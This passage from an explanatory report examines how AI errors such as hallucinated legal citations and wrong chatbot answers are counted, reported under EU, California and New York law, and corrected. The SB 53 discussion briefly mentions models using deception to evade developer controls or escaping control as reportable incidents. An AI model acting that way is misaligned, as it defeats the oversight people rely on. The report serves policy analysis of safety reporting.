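Databases also contain events that AI may not have caused. Lawyers were misquoting cases long before ChatGPT. A commentator at Above the Law writes that, until recently, such mistakes seldom drew much attention and almost never led to a penalty. Now a wrong citation immediately raises suspicion of AI use, and the person responsible may be the only one who knows whether AI caused the error.

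Matthew Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the 100 entries include suspected and disputed cases, and that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI. Other trackers may be less careful. In December 2026, Newsroom America carried a report about a database of AI failures that included a court case even though the lawyer had expressly denied using AI for the passage in question and the court hadn't established that AI was responsible. The denial could be false, since lawyers have good reason to deny using AI.

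The Air Canada case is similarly weak evidence about language models, because the chatbot may have been an older system that repeated a sentence an employee had written. Moffatt's chat took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (2026), a page on a personal website, nevertheless recommends the case to speakers as a simple example of a chatbot inventing a policy. The case is still good evidence that customers act on a chatbot's false statements.

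The OECD's process could introduce its own mistakes, since a language model writes the summaries and could misstate a detail as plausibly as the systems it describes. The OECD warns that entries may contain errors. Anyone relying on an entry should read the news stories or court documents behind it.

### What the counts can and can't support

A well-documented entry can prove that a kind of failure happens, and it often shows how the failure was discovered. The Avianca case proved that a chatbot could invent court decisions convincingly enough for lawyers to file them. One such case is enough reason for a law firm to start checking citations, even if it doesn't know how common the problem is.

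Estimating how common these errors are would require knowing how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI and how many of the errors nobody caught. Charlotin's database covers neither. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a failure that recurs, or harms many people, should count as one incident or many. If a newspaper did report the shop's refund error, the AI Incident Database would probably list it as one incident, whether the assistant had misled 5 customers or 5,000.

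Trends in reported incidents are also weak evidence of how often AI systems fail. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen by 50% year over year. As with user complaints, the rise may only mean that people are reporting a larger share of the failures. The OECD, which calls its monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' profits. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* adds that the AI Incident Database's figures for past years keep changing as editors add old events.

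The same problem affects the most encouraging recent trend, a fall in Charlotin's quarterly count. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin plausibly attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The legal-data company Vaquill recorded Charlotin's total as 2,184 cases on 10 October, so Charlotin had added about 150 by 23 November. At most 117 of these could belong to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older cases that Charlotin had only just learned of. More will probably follow. Part of the decline could also be due to a shift from invented cases to subtler errors that courts are less likely to catch.

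Incident databases are least useful for comparing models. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers named the AI tool, so the other 470 could have involved any tool. About 57 of the 117 mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 14 mentioned Claude. OpenAI's models therefore appeared about four times as often, but if lawyers used them eight times as often, they would have caused half as many cases per use. Nobody has published the usage figures needed to calculate those rates.

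## Reporting rules and proposals for faster correction

Public databases record a failure only after someone has made it public. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report failures directly. But these laws cover only severe events, so a subtle factual error would rarely qualify.

### What the three laws require

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the current text of the reporting rule, providers of these systems must report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

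- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents": a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a death or injury after a company loses control of a model, harm from a "catastrophic risk", and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, but the Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting*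 (2026) sets a much shorter deadline than SB 53 does.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | National market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the company becomes aware | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company decides, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred |
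| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| In effect from | Probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine up to $3 million for later violations. The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller developers must report too.

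The EU date is only probable, because sources disagree about it. High-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a week before then. According to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment postponed most of the duties in Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and its start date is listed as 2 August 2026 in *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The bank's reading makes more sense, because Article 73 covers only high-risk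 systems and the rules that define them are in the postponed chapter.

None of these deadlines starts when an error occurs, so even a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the 40 days during which the customer with the coat believed the wrong refund window. Under New York's wording, a developer cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal decision about whether an incident has occurred. But under all three laws, a company that doesn't look for errors will have fewer to report.

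### A wrong medicine interval under each law

Suppose a general-purpose assistant tells 6,000 people over 90 days that they can take a medicine every six hours, when the correct interval is eight. Someone who follows this advice could take four doses a day instead of three. Nobody has confirmed an injury, though a few people may have felt ill without suspecting the assistant.

Article 73 probably wouldn't apply, because a general assistant is unlikely to be a high-risk system. Latvijas Banka's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment and law enforcement, but not answering questions about medicines. The assistant could be high-risk if the provider marketed it as a medical device. But for medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries would fall under the EU's separate rules for those devices.

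Even if Article 73 did apply in full, the error wouldn't have done enough harm to require a report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples of serious harm to health, such as a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay or the impairment of a bodily function. The wrong interval would probably count as a malfunction, but companies don't have to report malfunctions that lead to no serious harm. Once a serious incident has occurred, they have to report it even if its link to the system is only reasonably likely.

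The provision on widespread infringements covers unlawful acts that are likely to harm people's collective interests in several EU countries, and the European Commission gives public health as an example of such an interest. But the same draft says that a widespread infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident.

The Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report incidents. This duty is more likely to cover the model behind a popular assistant, but it too applies only to serious incidents.

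In California and New York, the model might well be large enough for the reporting rules to apply, but the error is not one of the four reportable events. The closest event is harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A wrong answer about a medicine involves none of these, so it apparently wouldn't qualify even if it put 60 people in hospital. In the EU, one hospital stay could make the error reportable if the system was high-risk and not a medical device.

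The refund error is even further from meeting these thresholds. The European Commission treats damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use it for its intended purpose, but the customer can still wear her coat.

These limits are mostly deliberate. California's legislators wanted early warning of catastrophes, and the European Commission says that without a focus on serious incidents, authorities could receive many reports that require no action. But both state laws also include a modest provision that could help with ordinary errors, which requires a developer releasing a large new model to publish a way for people to contact it. This partly solves the problem raised by the NIST workshop participant who didn't know where to report a model's behaviour, although neither law requires the developer to reply.

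Both states must also let the public report critical safety incidents. They have to ask each person why the incident qualifies, and someone whose chatbot gave the wrong interval between doses of a medicine couldn't answer that. Officials may choose whether to read these reports, although they must review the ones from developers.

### Proposals that would cover more errors

Several researchers and organisations have proposed broader or more detailed reporting. The table lists the main proposals and the steps between error and correction that each would most likely shorten.

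| Proposal | Main idea | Step it could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| OECD common reporting framework | The same 29 criteria for reports everywhere | Sorting reports and finding a cause |
| CSET hybrid reporting | Mandatory and voluntary reports, including near misses and reports from the public | Reporting |
| Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines | Targets for how quickly companies detect incidents | Noticing |
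| Sidhu and colleagues' report template | Separate dates for the start, detection and end of an incident | Sorting reports and finding a cause |

The OECD published its framework in 2025 as a shared format for different countries and industries. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, reports cover how people were using the system, how independently it was operating, which groups it affected, and whether AI caused the harm directly or only contributed to it, with categories such as overreliance and human error. Standard categories make it easier to connect related reports. If one shop writes "chatbot gave bad returns info" and another writes "assistant misquoted policy", a person searching thousands of free-text reports could easily miss the connection. But the framework counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and it can't help with an error that nobody has noticed.

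Dixon and Frase, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue for a hybrid system. Mandatory reporting would cover all incidents, however minor, as well as near misses. Members of the public, researchers and journalists could also report voluntarily. The medicine error would probably qualify as a near miss, since it could have hurt someone.

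Near-miss reporting could also catch the refund error earlier. If a customer mentions to a clerk on day 20 that she still has 40 days to return her coat, the clerk can tell that something has misled her, and she still has time to get her money back. However, the clerk has to ask where she got the number and know where to report the error. Sidhu and colleagues point out that little work has been done on helping people with limited technical knowledge report incidents.

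Under the monitoring guidelines in the same paper, companies would set targets for their *mean time to detection*, the average time they take to discover an incident. Riskier systems would have stricter targets, and missing a target could lead to an outside audit. Companies would also recalibrate their alarms on a regular schedule and after every major update, and combine duplicates so that staff don't start ignoring alarms.

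A target like this could backfire with subtle errors, because the average includes only incidents the company detects. Suppose a company finds nine obvious errors after one day each and a subtle one after 191 days. Its mean time to detection is 20 days, but it would be one day if the company never found the subtle error. A company that started looking harder for old errors would therefore seem to be getting worse. Planting known errors, or publishing the number of old errors found each year, would make the measure harder to game.

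The template is simpler and probably more useful. It has fields for when the incident started, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal, and for whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. Readers of the shop's report could use those dates to calculate the detection and correction delays. The only date California and New York require on their forms is "the date" of the incident. Unless officials add more dates, their reports won't show how long incidents went undetected.

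The European Commission asks for all three dates in its draft form, but Sidhu and colleagues note that the form doesn't define the end date, which could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In the case of the refund error, the shop fixed its assistant on 8 May, but a customer who was told "60 days" on 7 May may go on believing it until July.

The template also lets a company send an incomplete first report and add details later, so it can warn others before it knows the cause. Article 73 allows this too. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, describes updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

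These ideas are largely untested, and Sidhu and colleagues present their own as starting points. They also reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Eight clearly described bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws, usually in security. Only six clearly described more general channels for reporting problems. The companies may have channels that these documents don't mention, but a researcher who finds a security flaw still seems to have a clearer way to report it than a customer who gets a wrong answer.

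### What hospitals, drug safety and aviation suggest

Health care already has a reporting scheme that accepts AI errors even when nobody was hurt. In 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. It asks hospitals and clinicians for reports and investigates them. A nurse who caught a hospital's chatbot giving the wrong interval between doses could report it there. Patients who got the same answer from a general assistant at home would probably have no clinician to report it.

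According to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*, there is no central record of how often wrong or misleading AI outputs reach patients, a gap ECRI wants to fill. HIT Consultant's *ECRI Expands Problem Reporting Network to Track Clinical AI Errors* gives results from ECRI's survey of 124 people responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading. Only 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, but another 35% weren't sure. The survey is small and can't provide an error rate, because it counts people rather than AI outputs. Still, nearly four times as many were unsure as knew of a case, which is striking because finding out about such errors is part of their job.

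Reporting schemes in medicine also miss a lot of harm. ECRI has a dataset of 8 million adverse events, yet it ranks the failure to recognise and report harm fifth in *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access*, its list of the ten biggest patient-safety concerns for 2026. A culture of blame is eighth. According to TechTarget, ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and to staff who don't feel safe speaking up. Customers of a clothes shop are unlikely to report more reliably than these staff, who are trained professionals with a duty to their patients.

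Drug regulators face the same problem, since they rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects, and many never do. But a patient who gets a rash can see it and report it without being sure that the drug caused it, and the regulator can look for a pattern across many reports. An assistant's wrong answer has no visible effect until someone acts on it, and even then the effect may be blamed on something else. For example, if an assistant wrongly tells a woman to take her medicine every six hours and she feels sick, she may tell her doctor, who reports nausea as a side effect of the drug, and neither of them may ever mention the assistant. Drug regulators could catch some of these cases by asking on their forms where the patient got her dosing instructions.

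Aviation is the usual model for near-miss reporting. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely used equivalent. The comparison only partly works, because a pilot who passes too close to another plane usually knows it, and an air traffic controller may too, whereas the customer who returned her coat on day 10 never learned of her near miss.

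Aviation incident reporting is a better model for staff than for customers, because clerks, nurses and support workers often know the right answer and see what happens when someone relies on a wrong one. Employers could give them a short form and promise not to penalise them for what they report, which would address both problems ECRI describes.

### How much companies should have to report

One argument for broad reporting is that small harms add up. If a wrong refund window costs 2,000 customers $80 each, they lose $160,000 in total, but no single loss seems worth reporting to a government. Sidhu and colleagues describe such harms as insignificant individually but severe in aggregate.

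Pooling reports can also reveal a pattern much sooner. In the earlier calculation, a company waited an average of 50 days for its first report of an error and 250 for its fifth. Suppose 25 such companies use the same model and have the same fault. A body that received all their reports would get one every two days on average, and the fifth after about ten days. Pooling helps in this way only when the companies' errors share a cause, such as a faulty model update. An error caused by an old policy page on one shop's server would still produce one report every 50 days on average.

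The main objection to requiring a form for every known error is the amount of work. In the earlier example, a large service made 48,000 major errors a day and received 96 reports about them. If each form took ten minutes, reporting those 96 errors would take 16 hours of work a day, which a large company could manage. But if the company improved its monitoring and found all 48,000, the forms would take 8,000 hours a day. The rule would thus punish companies for finding more errors.

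Companies could avoid most of this work by filing one report for each fault, with a count of the answers affected. According to act legal, the EU scheme already lets companies group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. Officials would still have to read the reports, and could miss a serious one among thousands of trivial ones. They could ask for prompt reports of severe harm and a quarterly summary of everything else, though a fault that seemed trivial at first might then wait three months for attention.

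Privacy is another concern, because a report about a medicine error could reveal who takes the medicine, even without a name. But most first reports don't need to include the conversation. "The assistant gave an interval of six hours instead of eight" identifies nobody, and an investigator who needs the full log to find the cause can ask for it later.

Companies also worry that a report could become evidence against them in court. California and New York reduce this risk by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws, and New York's law doesn't let individuals sue over violations. A court could still order a company to hand over its own records.

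Secrecy also keeps other companies from learning about a fault they may share. Both states will publish or send to legislators only anonymised annual summaries. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* sets a start date of 1 January 2027, and New York will start a year later. A fault that a developer reports in January 2027 might not appear in California's summaries until January 2028. Short, anonymous warnings to other users of the same model would be far more useful for correcting errors quickly.

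A broad duty to report would still leave out errors that companies haven't found. Regulators could address this by requiring providers of widely used assistants to check a random sample of answers and report what they found and how thoroughly they checked, even if they found no errors.

### Telling people who already received the wrong answer

Fixing the assistant doesn't correct what people already believe, and none of the three laws expressly requires a company to tell users that an earlier answer was wrong. Article 73 requires "corrective action" after a serious incident, which could include warning users, but it doesn't mention warnings. The state laws require reports to officials, who may pass them to other parts of government. Consumer law or the rules for medical devices might require a warning in some cases. Even the template by Sidhu and colleagues covers how many users an incident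 affected but not whether anyone told them.

A car maker can recall a faulty part because it knows which cars contain the part and can replace it. To recall a language model's answer, a company would have to find the people who received it, contact them and persuade them to believe the correction, and it would lose some of them at each step.

In the medicine example, 6,000 people received the wrong interval over 90 days. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, only about 2,000 of their conversations remain. The assistant may have written the interval as "every six hours", "every 6h" or "four times a day", so a search might find 90% of the remaining conversations, or 1,800. If 60% of those users have an account with contact details, the provider can write to 1,080 people. If half of them read the message, the correction reaches 540 people, or 9% of those who got the wrong answer.

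These percentages are invented, but they show two reasons early detection matters. If the company had found the error after 30 days, only 2,000 people would have received it, and all of their conversations would still be in the logs. At the same rates, there would again be 540 readers, but they would make up 27% of the people affected.

Law's experiment with chatbot statements suggests that people respond to a warning about a specific claim, so a correction that reads only "You may have received inaccurate information" would probably do little. A better message would say that the assistant gave an interval of six hours and that the correct one is eight. But if that message appeared on a shared phone, a whole family could learn which medicine someone takes. The company could send a neutral notification and show the details only after the user logs in, although fewer people would then see them.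 It would also need to avoid sending the correction to people who had received the right answer, because some of them might start to doubt it.

The deployer often has to send the message, because it has the customers' contact details while the provider may have only the conversations. The European Commission's draft guidance would give deployers of high-risk systems 24 hours to tell the provider about a serious incident. For a recall, the provider would also have to tell the deployer quickly.

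The refund error is easier for the shop to correct. If a weekly test had revealed the mistake on 12 March, the shop could have emailed the customer while she still had 19 days to return her coat. Even on 28 April, it could have accepted returns for 60 days from anyone the assistant had given that figure. It wouldn't have needed to find those customers, because the ones who wanted a refund would have contacted the shop.
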